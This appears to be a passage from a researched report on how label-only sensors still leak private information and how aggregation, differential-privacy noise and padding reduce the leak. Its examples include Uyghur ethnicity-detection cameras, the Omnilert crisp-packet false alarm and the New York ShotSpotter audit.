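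The landlord can conclude that Marta usually goes to her bedroom a little before eleven and gets up at about twenty to seven, but he can't tell whether she sleeps or reads in between. Her absences are clearer. The flat is empty on working days from about half past seven until nearly six, which would also be useful information for a burglar. She almost certainly spent Saturday night elsewhere, because the hall sensor detected nobody for 33 hours and even someone ill in bed would normally cross the hall to reach the bathroom.

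She may have had a visitor on Wednesday evening, or she may have been pacing while on the phone. A second sensor would help settle this. If one at the street door reported "2 people" entering at 18:01 and "1 person" leaving at 23:41, a visitor would be the most likely explanation.

Thursday looks like illness, with four trips across the hall during the night and then a day at home. A late night followed by a day off would look much the same. If the landlord also saw a work rota showing Marta on shift on Thursday and Friday, he could rule out the day off.

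The rota would be just as useful to someone who had the labels from every flat in the building but no names or flat numbers. They could look for the flat that empties at half past seven on the days Marta works, then read the labels for the rest of her week.

### What researchers have inferred from real homes

Removing addresses and room names from the records gives limited protection. The program in *Privacy Mining from IoT-based Smart Homes* (2018) used only motion sensors' identifiers and the times they detected movement. It inferred the sensors' relative positions, then identified most of the bedroom and kitchen sensors based on the assumption that people are usually in their bedrooms between 2 and 6 am and in the kitchen or dining room between 6 and 7 pm. *PDS* (2020) inferred more from records of a couple's home. It identified four sensors by the entrance, listed the couple's absences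 by date, and found that they stayed out of the bedrooms between 4 and 7 pm, when activity in the kitchen and dining room increased.

Much of the evidence about sleep and illness comes from research on caring for older people, who often prefer motion sensors to cameras. *In-Home Monitoring Technology for Aging in Place*, a review of this field, describes a study in which simple sensors tracked how long people slept, how long they took to fall asleep and how often they woke. The results correlated strongly with social workers' records of the same people's sleep.

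Visitors are harder to detect. *Using Sensor Graphs for Monitoring the Effect on the Performance* describes flats fitted with motion sensors and door contacts, where residents still had a button to press whenever somebody else came or went.

Illness is even harder to infer. *Digital remote monitoring for screening and early detection of urinary tract infections* (Capstick, Palermo and colleagues, 2024) reports on 117 people with dementia who were monitored at home. In people outside its training data, a model using three days of data at a time detected 65 per cent of infections and correctly ruled out infection in 71 per cent of the cases without one. Bathroom visits were among the most useful signs, but the model also used a record of earlier infections and data from a sleep mat, which significantly improved its results. The motion sensors could not distinguish the patient from other people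 in the house.

As with gunshot alerts, most flags would be false if the event were rare. If a person had an infection on one day in a hundred, about 98 of every 100 flagged days would be false alarms. A nurse can follow up a false alarm with a urine test, but an insurer who treated the flag as a diagnosis and raised the person's premium would usually be wrong.

Sound labels reveal routines in a similar way. *Unsupervised learning human's activities by overexpressed recognized non-speech sounds* (2013) used 319,204 instances of 50 sound labels chosen to suit older people's homes. The method identified several household activities from labels that occurred together within a minute or followed one another a minute later.

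More recent work shows two limits on what labels reveal. In *Probing Large Audio-Language Models for Compositional Understanding of Sounding Actions*, Olvera, Stamatiadis and colleagues (2026) tested AI models that take sound as input and answer in text. The models could not reliably work out an activity, such as setting a table, from the individual sounds that make it up. However, they had only the audio, whereas someone with months of labels also knows the time of day and the household's habits. The other limit is that people can be present but silent. *From Sound to Occupancy* (2026), which describes a microphone system for buildings, distinguishes between detecting a sound made by a person and inferring that a person is there, since somebody reading quietly may make no sound for an hour.

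One variant of that system sends the probability of every sound class each second instead of just the most likely class. The log₂(k) limit does not apply to this output, because the recipient gets k probabilities rather than one of k labels. The system's designers give no formal privacy guarantee for this variant.

Language models may make long records easier to interpret. The system in *Knowledge Graph-Guided Temporal Behavior Interpretation with a Local LLM Agent* (2026) turns sensor events into daily summaries. A small language model in the home then interprets several days together, because single events, or even single days, reveal too little about changes in a routine. Running the model at home keeps the records from outsiders, but a company that already receives the labels could run a larger model on its own servers.

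Companies often receive far more labels than they need. In *PFirewall*, Chi, Zeng and colleagues (2021) connected five devices to a hub for Samsung's SmartThings home-automation system without setting up any automations. Samsung's cloud service still received a stream of readings from the devices, including motion and temperature. In four test installations, the researchers could withhold 97 per cent of the data without affecting the automations.

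### Finding individuals in head counts

Building managers often count the people in each room to heat and cool only the rooms in use. These counts don't identify anyone, but Wang and Tague (2014) showed in *Non-Invasive User Tracking via Passive Sensing* that combining them with an office directory can reveal individual movements. If two people are in a meeting room and one leaves and enters office 202, the counts don't show which of them moved. But the directory lists whose office it is, and most people return to their own office far more often than they visit a colleague's. Wang and Tague's program estimates how likely each person is to go from any room to any other, then searches for the set of routes that best fits all the counts.

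The test used location records of four people in an office building with 14 rooms, from the ten days when all four were there. The program learned from nine days and tried to reconstruct the tenth. It got 96 per cent of movements right with counts every second, but fewer than 20 per cent with counts every 128 seconds. Accuracy also fell with larger groups, to about 61 per cent for 20 simulated people with counts every second.

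A later experiment suggests that reporting less often doesn't solve the problem. In *Privacy-Enhanced Architecture for Occupancy-based HVAC Control*, Jia, Dong and colleagues (2016) used the same collection of recordings with one count a minute, and their attacker placed people correctly 96.8 per cent of the time. Always guessing "outside" would be right 77 per cent of the time, because people spend most of the day elsewhere, but the attack eliminated about 86 per cent of the errors that this guess would make. Jia and colleagues used a different algorithm, different days and a different way of scoring, so it's hard to say why their attacker did so much better at a slow reporting rate. Their result still gives building managers a reason not to assume that one count a minute is safe.

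Both attackers had learned people's habits from days when those people's real movements were known. An insider could get this information more easily than a stranger. The main weakness of both experiments is that they tracked only four real people. Wang and Tague could find no other suitable public data, and people would probably be much harder to tell apart in a building with hundreds of workers and shared desks.

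### Four places and times

Phone records are easier to exploit than head counts because an identifier already links all the places a phone has been. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied 15 months of such records for 1.5 million people, with locations given only to the nearest antenna and the nearest hour. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95 per cent of people, meaning that no one else's record contained the same four. An observer who knew where someone had been on four occasions could therefore find that person's record and read the rest of it.

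Critics objected that far fewer people would be unique in a larger dataset, and one estimate put the share at only 1 per cent among about 20 million people. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this with three months of records from a million people. Two points singled out 69 per cent of them, three points 93 per cent and four points 98 per cent. Using a statistical model to extrapolate to 60 million people, the researchers estimated that four points would still single out 93 per cent. They also calculated a lower bound of 22 per cent, which depends on fewer assumptions but still assumes that people move independently of one another.

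The critics' method assumed that everyone who was not unique had exactly one double, which gives the lowest possible estimate. Farzanehfar and colleagues tried it on their own data, using 200,000 people to predict the result for a million. It predicted that two points would single out 30 per cent, but the true figure was about 70 per cent. This is good evidence against the 1 per cent estimate, though the 93 per cent figure is still an extrapolation.

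The share also varies by place. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four points singled out nearly 75 per cent of phone users in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, and that more points raised this only to about 80 per cent. Ordinary facts such as addresses can serve as points. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites a study in which someone who knew home and work addresses could identify up to 35 per cent of a network's users from the two phone masts they used most.

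Disguising the places and dates may not help either. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) recovered the real locations and dates from an anonymized public dataset of 100,000 people's movements in Japan. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not go on to identify anyone.

These figures do not apply directly to a network of "person present" sensors. Its labels have no identifier, so a label from Mill Street and another from the station could concern any two people. The phone results apply much more closely to camera systems that give each pedestrian a track number or compare embeddings. A place that only one person regularly uses, such as Marta's flat or a private office, can also act as an identifier. Cavicchioli, Xia and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *CityOS*, a design for controlling what city sensors release. They warn that data from a single site can build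 up into a sensitive picture over time, but consider linking observations across sites the greatest risk.

### Labels that do harm by themselves

"Person present" labels reveal little until an observer collects many of them and links them to other information. A label of "Uyghur" or "not Uyghur" also contains only one bit, but a single report of it can put a person in danger. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from north-western China, and the Chinese government has detained them in large numbers since 2016.

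In November 2019, IPVM, a US organisation that investigates the surveillance industry, reported that Hikvision had advertised a camera with this ability on its Chinese website. Hikvision is the world's largest maker of surveillance equipment. According to the product page, the camera could recognise a person's sex, skin colour and ethnicity, "such as Uyghurs, Han", as well as beards and glasses, with at least 90 per cent accuracy. The page had been online for about seven months, and Hikvision deleted it soon after IPVM asked about it.

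Demand for ethnicity detection came from the Chinese state. Conor Healy, IPVM's government director, gave evidence to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London. His *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (2021) cites a 2017 draft standard from China's Ministry of Public Security that listed "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur" among the attributes that face-recognition systems should detect. The ministry never published the draft, but a standard issued the same year included "ethnicity", and several local governments asked for Uyghur detection by name in tenders for camera networks. Huawei and the face-recognition company Megvii recorded in a test report that a "Uyghur alarm" had passed. Dahua, the second-largest manufacturer, described its policing software as providing "real-time Uyghur warnings". It had earlier denied selling an ethnicity-recognition function, according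 to Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police*.

IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled* reports that Hikvision later told a Danish newspaper, without offering proof, that it had removed its minority-recognition function with a firmware update. In December 2022, a county on the island of Hainan awarded a $6 million contract that specified Hikvision equipment with Uyghur detection, according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023). In October 2023, *Hikvision allegedly deploys "ethnic minority" detecting video surveillance technology* (Rollet and Kashga, 2023) reported that a guide to the company's latest software still listed the question "are they an ethnic minority", which Hikvision also deleted when IPVM asked about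 it.

These documents are strong evidence that companies built the function and that officials ordered it, but weaker evidence of how many cameras used it or how well it worked. Healy quotes a 2019 New York Times investigation that found the authorities were using face recognition to pick out Uyghurs and record their movements. Axios' *Hikvision cameras help Xinjiang police ensnare Uyghurs* (2022) relays evidence from leaked police files that footage from Hikvision cameras led to the detention of specific Uyghurs, but that evidence concerns the footage, not the ethnicity label.

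On-device classification offers no protection here. A camera could classify someone as Uyghur, delete the image within a second and send the police only the label. It would meet the definition of a label-only system and still alert the police.

Better accuracy wouldn't solve the problem either, because a perfect classifier would avoid flagging anyone else by mistake but would still expose every Uyghur who walked past a camera.

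A label describing a person poses a greater privacy risk when it can be linked to other data. Healy describes a policing platform in Xinjiang that combines cameras with "wifi sniffers", devices that record the identifiers of nearby phones, so that officials can connect a person on camera with a particular phone. A patent from the AI company SenseTime gives the example of searching for "a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard", which adds ethnicity to attributes that can already pick someone out of a crowd.

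Labels for emotion or distress are harder to judge because some recipients would use them to help. Au-Yeung, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Passive Infrared Motion Sensors Improved the Detection Accuracy of Nocturnal Agitation*, studied a 64-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease in a care unit, who had been agitated on 17 of 96 nights. Adding four motion sensors to a wrist monitor made it easier to detect those nights. A study of one patient shows that such detection is possible, but not how well it would work for others. A nurse who received the label "Agitated, 03:10" could go to his room, but a landlord or manager who received the same label about a tenant or employee would learn something about that person's mental health. Erasing the recording does not prevent this, so the designer has to restrict who receives the label or decide not to compute it.

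## How aggregation, noise and padding reduce the leak

A designer who decides that a label is worth collecting can still make a long sequence of labels less revealing. The sensor can send totals instead of individual labels, deliberately make some reports wrong, or send meaningless messages so that an eavesdropper cannot tell when the sensor has detected something. All of these methods have drawbacks, which are too serious for some sensors.

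### Adding labels together

Aggregation means replacing individual labels with totals. The sensor in Marta's hall could report only how many minutes in each hour it had detected a person. Sending 24 numbers a day instead of 1,440 labels would lower the limit on how many bits it can reveal, but her landlord would still learn nearly as much. Her four trips across the hall early on Thursday fell in four different hours, so he would see four ones in a row, and her weekend away would appear as 32 zeros. A weekly total would hide both, but he would learn little from it except roughly how active she had been at home.

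Aggregating data across people usually reduces the leak more than aggregating it over time. A landlord who wants to know when to heat the stairwell needs only the number of occupied flats. However, he cannot turn down the heating in the empty flats, because the number doesn't show which ones they are.

Organisations that publish counts often withhold any figure that covers fewer than a minimum number of people, such as ten. This stops the landlord from getting a figure for flat 6 alone. It does not help when everyone in the group has the same label. If a sensor reports that all 12 people in a waiting room were agitated, anyone who knows that Marta was there also knows her label.

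Subtraction can defeat the rule too. Suppose the landlord may ask how many flats are occupied in any group of at least ten. He asks about flats 1 to 12 and gets 9, then leaves out flat 6 and gets 8. Marta must be at home, although both groups were large enough. Overlapping periods cause the same problem, because the count for 08:00–09:00 minus the count for 08:01–09:00 gives the count for a single minute. In *BR-MoE*, a proposed design for traffic cameras, Rezaei (2026) likewise warns that combining several coarse reports can expose a detailed event.

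An operator can fix the groups and periods in advance so that no two overlap, but then nobody can ask a new question. A caretaker who already knows which of the other eleven flats are occupied can still work out whether the twelfth is.

### Wrong answers on purpose

Random errors, or noise, make subtraction much less useful because nobody can be sure that a difference of one is real. The simplest way to add noise to a yes-or-no label is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. The sensor sends the true label with a fixed probability and the opposite label the rest of the time, so Marta can plausibly deny any single report.

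Differential privacy puts a number on this protection. Let M be a procedure that releases results with some randomness, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

At ε = 0, the probability of each result is the same whatever any one person's data contains, so the results cannot depend on anyone's data. Larger values of ε allow more accurate results but give less protection.

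Randomised response just meets the limit if the sensor reports the true label with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε). At ε = 1, that is 73 per cent. A "person" label is then 2.72 times as likely when Marta is in the hall as when she is not. An observer who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that she was there should raise it to 23 per cent after seeing this label.

The operator can still learn about large groups. If 300 homes out of 1,000 are occupied and each sends one such label, about 408 will report a person. Anyone who knows the error rate can correct for it, and the corrected estimate will be within 30 homes of the truth about two times in three.

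Repetition weakens the protection quickly. When a system releases several results about the same person, the values of ε add up, as *Differentially Private Trajectory Data Publication* (2011) explains. In an hour, a sensor in an empty flat would send about 16 false "person" labels and 44 true "no person" labels, leaving little doubt that the flat was empty. To stay within ε = 1 for a whole day, the sensor would have to divide that ε among 1,440 labels. The labels would then be useless, because each would be true only about 50.02 per cent of the time. An operator would need roughly 43 years of them to tell, with 95 per cent confidence, whether a hall was always occupied or always empty.

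*Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) distinguishes event-level privacy, which protects a single entry in a stream of data, from user-level privacy, which protects a person's whole contribution. A designer who chose the weaker, event-level guarantee could let the device report each label truthfully 73 per cent of the time, but this would protect only the fact that Marta was in the hall at 02:14, not the fact that she was away for the weekend. The same work describes pan-privacy, in which the program's internal state is also differentially private, so anyone who breaks in or serves a subpoena can obtain only noisy figures. This would suit a street sensor that keeps running totals in memory.

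No value of ε prevents people from drawing conclusions from general patterns. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, examined classifiers trained on images of handwritten digits whose labels were protected at ε = 0.1. With the most accurate method, an attacker who ran the classifier on the training images could recover about 96 per cent of the protected labels, because a classifier that has learned to read digits can read those ones too. They show that ε instead limits the attacker's advantage over someone who knows only the general pattern, to at most 46 percentage points at ε = 1 and 5 points at ε = 0.1. If noisy statistics show that nearly every flat in Marta's building is empty at eleven on weekdays, the landlord can guess that hers is too, whether or not her sensor contributed.

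### Noise on a busy street

Noise does much less damage to counts of many people. A street sensor can add noise to each total before sending anything, so the operator never receives the exact figure. A common choice is Laplace noise, a random number that is equally likely to be positive or negative. Its average size, called its "scale", has to equal the most that one person could change the results, divided by ε.

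Suppose a sensor publishes 24 hourly counts a day, and one person can add at most 1 to each. That person can change the counts by 24 in total, so at ε = 1 each count needs noise of scale 24. On a street where 2,000 people pass in an hour, the average error is 24 people, or 1.2 per cent, and 95 per cent of errors are smaller than 72 people. At four in the morning, when perhaps ten people pass, the average error is more than twice the count.

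Most passers-by get more protection than they need, because the noise has to cover someone who is there every hour. If the designer assumed that nobody appears in more than two different hours, noise of scale 2 would be enough, but a street vendor who stayed for 12 hours would then be protected only at ε = 6. *Infinite Stream Estimation under Personalized w-Event Privacy* (2025) considers this problem for drivers who report data continuously. In its example, protecting every driver over eight time slots gives an average squared error of 128 per slot, although 98 of them need less protection. The paper proposes methods that account for each person's requirement.

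A camera may also count the same person more than once, for example if it loses sight of them behind a bus. Cavicchioli and colleagues tested a tracking program on four public videos and matched 191 people to its records. The program correctly gave 56.5 per cent of them a single number, but it gave one person nine. They therefore set the limit at 9 for operators who trust the tracker, and suggest a limit such as 100 for those who want a guarantee that does not depend on it. If those limits applied to each hour in the example above, the noise would have a scale of 216 or 2,400, the second of which is larger than the count itself.

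They also simulated noisy releases using 30 days of bicycle counts from New York's Williamsburg Bridge. With the limit of 9 and ε = 1, the typical relative error was 277 per cent for hourly counts, 29 per cent for six-hour counts and 8 per cent for twelve-hour counts. Quiet hours probably account for much of the hourly figure, since a small error is a large share of a small count. The privacy guarantee is also weaker than "ε = 1" might suggest, because it covers a person for only one tracking period of a few minutes. Someone who stays longer or comes back loses more privacy. In their design, each sensor broadcasts the privacy loss so that a passer-by's phone can keep a running total.

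Noise therefore works for statistics but not for alarms about single events. If a gunshot sensor used randomised response at ε = 1 and reported once a minute, it would send about 387 false gunshot reports a day and miss 27 per cent of real shots. Reducing the errors to a level police could tolerate would require an ε so large that the noise would protect almost nothing.

### Hiding short visits in video

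Many privacy programs for video find faces and blur them, so they fail whenever they miss one. *Privid* (Cangialosi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by protecting everything visible for no longer than a set time, whether or not software recognises it. The camera's owner chooses the maximum number of appearances and the maximum duration of each. Someone visible for 30 seconds on entering a building and 10 seconds on leaving falls within a limit of two appearances of 30 seconds each.

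The Privid system cuts the video into short pieces and runs the analyst's program on each one separately. The program returns a limited number of rows for each piece, such as one per car, and Privid combines the rows into a statistic and adds Laplace noise. Because the program cannot carry information from one piece to the next, a short event can affect only a few pieces. With five-second pieces, a 30-second appearance touches at most seven. If the program returns up to ten rows per piece, two such appearances can change at most 140 rows, so a count of rows needs noise of scale 140 at ε = 1. That much noise would make a one-minute count useless but barely affect a count for a busy month.

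The method requires people to trust the camera's owner, who keeps the raw video and runs the queries. This is the opposite of a label-only system, although a sensor could apply the same mathematics and then erase its recordings. The owner also has to know how long people stay in view. Cangialosi and colleagues estimated this with ordinary tracking software on ten-minute samples from three cameras. On a city street, the software missed 76 per cent of the people and vehicles, but its estimate of the longest stay was 354 seconds, safely above the true 270. On a university campus, the estimate was 83 seconds, only two above the true figure.

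Protection weakens gradually for people who exceed the limits. If someone enters and leaves the building every day, their presence on any one day is protected at ε, but whether they were there at all that week is protected only at 7ε. With ε = 1, a result could be up to 1,100 times as likely if they had been there during the week, compared with 2.72 times for a single day.

With ε = 1 for each query, Privid's reported accuracy was 79 to 99 per cent relative to running the same queries without it. The lowest figure was for counting people who walked towards the campus over 12 hours. Some of the highest were for queries that passers-by hardly affect, such as what share of the trees had leaves, so the range overstates how accurately Privid counts people. Cangialosi and colleagues also exclude security searches, such as looking for a missing child, because these must identify an individual.

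*GeoPrivd* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later extended the idea to questions about traffic across a city, where the system has to limit the effect of a whole journey, not just one appearance. Cavicchioli and colleagues use Privid's cautious assumption for operators who do not trust the tracker. Their design also does more to limit stored data, since it processes video at the roadside and deletes any data without added noise after a period they expect to be days long.

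Rezaei proposes turning noisy counts into written traffic reports. He has not yet tested the proposal, but his calculations show a problem with the pedestrian figure. Each minute, the camera would report an average number of pedestrians, capped at six. Protecting a two-second event, with the planned privacy budget split equally among four kinds of information, would require adding noise of scale 8 to that figure, so the average error would be larger than the highest number the camera could report.

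### What encrypted messages give away

Aggregation and noise limit what the operator learns. Padding protects against outsiders who can see the sensor's messages but not read them. Encryption hides a message's contents, but usually not its length or timing. With many kinds of encryption, a message containing "breaking_glass" would be seven bytes longer than one containing "gunshot". Padding every message to the same length hides this difference with little overhead. Timing is harder to hide, since a sensor that transmits only when it detects something reveals the event by transmitting. This is a side channel, a leak through the device's behaviour instead of its messages.

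In *Keeping the Smart Home Private with Smart(er) IoT Traffic Shaping*, Apthorpe, Huang and colleagues (2018) tested 14 household devices and found that each device's encrypted traffic revealed activity. One was a Nest camera set to detect motion locally and upload a snapshot only when it found some. The researchers pointed it at a white screen on which a black square moved every two minutes, and each movement caused a clear spike in traffic. A sleep monitor's traffic showed when its user went to bed at 00:30, got up briefly at 06:30 and rose for the day at 09:15.

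Activity in other homes may be harder to infer. *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2025) used encrypted wireless traffic to track a phone's position and the use of televisions and computers over a day, but had only minimal success inferring the state of simpler smart devices.

Sending labels instead of video removes one leak. Compressed video takes up more data when more of the picture changes, so the size of an encrypted stream follows the movement in front of the camera. In *Tracking without Seeing*, Yetim, Dong and colleagues (2026) used the traffic from four cameras to locate a vehicle to within 2.33 metres on average, without seeing the pictures. They simulated one moving vehicle and fixed cameras, so tracking on a crowded street would be much harder. Fixed-length labels would not vary in size, although their timing could still reveal that something had passed.

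A chip's power use is another side channel, because different calculations draw slightly different amounts of current. Wang and colleagues' gunshot detector runs its neural network only after a loud sound, and this extra work probably shows in its power use. Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, measured the power use of two small processors as they classified standard test images, to find out whether an image had been used to train the classifier. Their best score was 0.907, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The power measurements also contained information about which class the network had chosen.

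That is some evidence that a device can leak its label without sending it, but Sanjaya and Mishra did not test sounds or street scenes. Their attack also requires physical access to the device, the ability to feed it chosen inputs and an identical device to practise on. Someone with that much access to a lamp post could more easily hide a microphone there.

### The cost of constant dummy traffic

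A device can hide the timing of real messages by sending a message at fixed intervals, using a dummy when it has no real one to send. The operator's server discards the dummies. Apthorpe and colleagues found that keeping their household devices usable under this scheme took about 40 kilobytes of extra traffic a second, or 104 gigabytes a month.

A label-only sensor would use far less data. If the breaking-glass detector sent one 115-byte message every minute, it would use about 5 megabytes a month before encryption overhead, but an alert might wait up to a minute. Sending a message every second would shorten the wait and raise the total to about 300 megabytes, which is still little for a device with a wired connection.

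*I Send, Therefore I Leak* (Leu, Puddu and colleagues, 2018) examines battery-powered sensors that use LoRa, a low-power radio system that can carry short messages for kilometres. These sensors save energy by switching on the radio only when something happens, so an eavesdropper several hundred metres away could learn when cars arrive or a meeting room fills up. Constant transmission would hide the timing of these events, but it would drain the battery and occupy a radio channel that many sensors share. A detector that normally sends ten alerts a day would transmit 144 times as often if it sent one message a minute.

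Random padding is a compromise between constant padding and none. Apthorpe and colleagues' version makes all real activity produce the same pattern of traffic and adds copies of that pattern at random times. If real activity occurs in 1 per cent of periods and the device adds fake activity to 10 per cent of the others, only about 9 per cent of the apparent events are real. By their formula, and with no other background traffic, this uses about 12 times as much data as no padding, compared with 111 times for constant padding.

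The fakes have to be convincing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (2025) reports that researchers could still classify traffic from the full range of message sizes, despite some padding. Even perfect fakes leave the other 89 per cent of periods silent. An eavesdropper can be sure that nothing happened in those periods, which may matter more to a burglar than knowing when events occurred.

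## What happens after an alert

Padding can hide an alert from an eavesdropper, but the operator still receives it and usually has someone investigate. That person may see faces, number plates or a driving licence, none of which came from the sensor.

### From a place to a name

Suppose the microphone on Mill Street sends an alert for breaking glass at 02:14. The alert gives the device, time and address but doesn't identify anyone. A dispatcher responds by turning the nearest camera towards the address, as the French city of Orléans planned to do with its own street microphones. She sees a man in a red coat walking away. The alert is now linked to a particular man, though she doesn't know who he is. She describes him to a patrol, and officers stop him three streets away and ask for identification. They then enter his name in the incident record for the breaking glass.

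The man was singled out on camera, and police learned his name when they stopped him. Erasing the sound at the microphone did not affect either step. If a dropped bottle caused the alert, the police now have a record that connects him by name with a break-in that never happened.

New York's gunshot alerts follow a similar route. According to the New York City Comptroller, the vendor's reviewers are expected to decide within 60 seconds whether a sound was gunfire. The police then learn how many shots the system detected, whether several people seemed to be shooting and whether a weapon was automatic. Officers receive the alert on their phones, and the department can view the location through its street cameras.

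Records of an incident can leave out the software's part in it. On the French railways, software reported that somebody had entered a tunnel closed to the public. A video operator saw the person on the live picture and called a security team, who issued a penalty. The paperwork named the operator as the witness but did not mention the software, according to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (2025), the official evaluation of France's trial of such systems. The committee explains that a human made the actual observation. That is true, but someone contesting the penalty could not have learned from the paperwork why the operator was looking at that tunnel.

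### Why most alerts about rare events are false

A city with 1,000 sensors that each classify one second of sound at a time makes 1,000 × 86,400 = 86.4 million classifications a day. If the classifier wrongly reports a gunshot in one window out of every million, it produces about 86 false alerts a day. Suppose two real shots occur and the system detects 90 per cent of real shots, or 1.8 a day on average. The share of alerts that are true is then

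1.8 / (1.8 + 86.4) ≈ 0.02.

About 2 per cent of alerts are true, although the classifier is wrong about only one quiet second in a million. For half the alerts to be true, it could be wrong about only one quiet second in 48 million.

The calculation counts every second at every sensor separately. In practice, one firework might set off five sensors at once, and an operator would merge those reports into a single alert. ShotSpotter's requirement that three sensors agree also removes errors that affect only one device, such as when somebody slams a van door beneath it. It does not help with fireworks, which all three sensors pick up.

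A dispatcher who receives only labels sees 88 alerts that look alike and cannot tell which two are real. A confidence score helps a little, but it comes from the same network that made the mistakes. She can send a patrol to every alert or start ignoring them. The Comité d'évaluation found that too many false alerts make staff lose trust in a system.

Sending a short clip with each alert lets a reviewer check it before the police respond. Suppose the reviewer listens to every clip, rejects 95 per cent of the false alerts and passes 95 per cent of the true ones. About 4.3 false alerts and 1.7 true ones then reach the police each day, so 28 per cent of the alerts they receive are true, and patrols go out six times a day instead of 88.

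The drawback is that 88 clips a day leave the sensors, and about 86 of them contain no gunshot. At one second each, they add up to about a minute and a half out of 86.4 million seconds of sound, a very small share. But clips sent by mistake are more likely than random street noise to be loud and sudden, and some may include people shouting.

### What deletion does to the person who is stopped

Deleting the sound protects bystanders, but it can harm the man in the red coat, because the recording might have shown that the noise was a bottle breaking, not a window. Keeping or sending a clip gives him a chance to clear himself, but it also exposes whatever the bystanders said in that second.

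In its trial on the Paris metro, the transport company RATP kept video for 24 hours so that staff could check alerts. That gave staff time to look again, but the video would be gone by the time someone heard of an accusation a week later. A designer could have the device encrypt each clip and give the key to a court, which would open the clip only at the request of the person who was stopped. This seems a better compromise than deleting everything, although residents would have to trust the court not to open clips for anyone else.

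### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, ate a bag of Doritos outside with friends after football practice and put the empty bag in his pocket. He told The Banner, a local news outlet, that minutes later police officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, but found only the bag.

The school system uses Omnilert, software that searches footage from thousands of ordinary school cameras for guns. Staff who receive an alert can also watch the video that triggered it, so this is not a label-only system. When the review step worked as planned, staff could check the alert against the video, which a label alone would not have allowed.

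Omnilert issued the alert at 19:04. By 19:06, three people had reviewed and cancelled it, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). They were the school system's executive director of school safety, its safety manager, and a state school-safety facilitator based in the county police department. Under the rules, the cancellation should have ended the matter, since only the safety office decides whether to call the police. Others receive alerts only for their information.

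The process failed in the next eleven minutes. The state's Inspector General for Education found that fifteen people had received the notification, five in the school system and ten in the police department, The Banner reported. The school's principal, one of the fifteen, opened the link in a text message, paused the video and enlarged the student's hand. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone this way could miss the cancellation notice. At 19:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who phoned the local precinct because it was after hours. The first patrol arrived at 19:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

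By then, three reviewers had rejected the alert, but the patrol received a stronger claim than the software had made and no sign that anyone doubted it. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes footage in which the officers soon voice doubts of their own. The principal noticed the cancellation only after talking to police who had already cleared the grounds.

Omnilert and the inspector general disagree about what caused the false alert. In Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*, an Omnilert spokesman blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way the student held it. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, not to the bag. The student did not agree that the image looked like a gun when police showed it to him, and a label-only camera would have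 left no image for anyone to dispute.

The inspector general also found no bias, because the software does not consider race or gender. The student is Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part. He asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. The finding doesn't answer that question, because the principal, not the software, made that decision. It also doesn't rule out bias in the software. Software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about people with darker skin, and only a comparison of error rates would show whether Omnilert does.

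Fewer than 1 per cent of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police, so the school system depends heavily on its reviewers. The inspector general advised it to reconsider how many people receive alerts, to have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and to hold training twice a year. Investigators could not confirm who had attended the original training because they received no attendance records. Removing the picture from everyone's phone when the alert was cancelled might have prevented this incident more reliably than training. WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that a few weeks later, officers searched Parkville High, another school in the county, after an Omnilert alert and found no weapon.

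### How often gunshot alerts are right

New York's police responded to 940 ShotSpotter alerts in June 2023. They found evidence of a shooting, such as shell casings, a victim or a witness, in 122 cases, or 13 per cent. In 47 cases they concluded that something else, such as firecrackers, had caused the noise. They could not confirm a shooting in the other 771. In the other months that the New York City Comptroller examined, the confirmed share ranged from 8 to 20 per cent. All these alerts had already passed the vendor's human reviewers.

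The NYPD objected that a lack of evidence "is not definitive proof that no crime has occurred", as quoted in the New York City Comptroller's audit, *NYPD's ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection System*. The department added that the arrival of officers deters crime anyway. SoundThinking, the vendor, called the audit "gravely misinformed" (Newsday) and argued that it used the wrong measures (Smart Cities Dive).

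Somebody can fire a gun and leave nothing for officers to find, as the NYPD says, so the figures for June show only that between 13 and 95 per cent of the alerts were real. Because the department does not track whether unconfirmed alerts later turn out to be shootings, it cannot show that the true figure is near the top of that range. Officers spent an average of 32 minutes on each unconfirmed alert.

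The contract gave the vendor little reason to narrow the range. It measured performance as

alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed).

A false alert raises the score because it counts as an alert sent. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five, for a score of 78 per cent. Another 165 alerts about fireworks would have raised the score to the contract's target of 90 per cent. The New York City Comptroller later refused to register a renewal of the contract, mainly on procurement grounds. *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* repeats the criticism that the contract's terms reward over-reporting.

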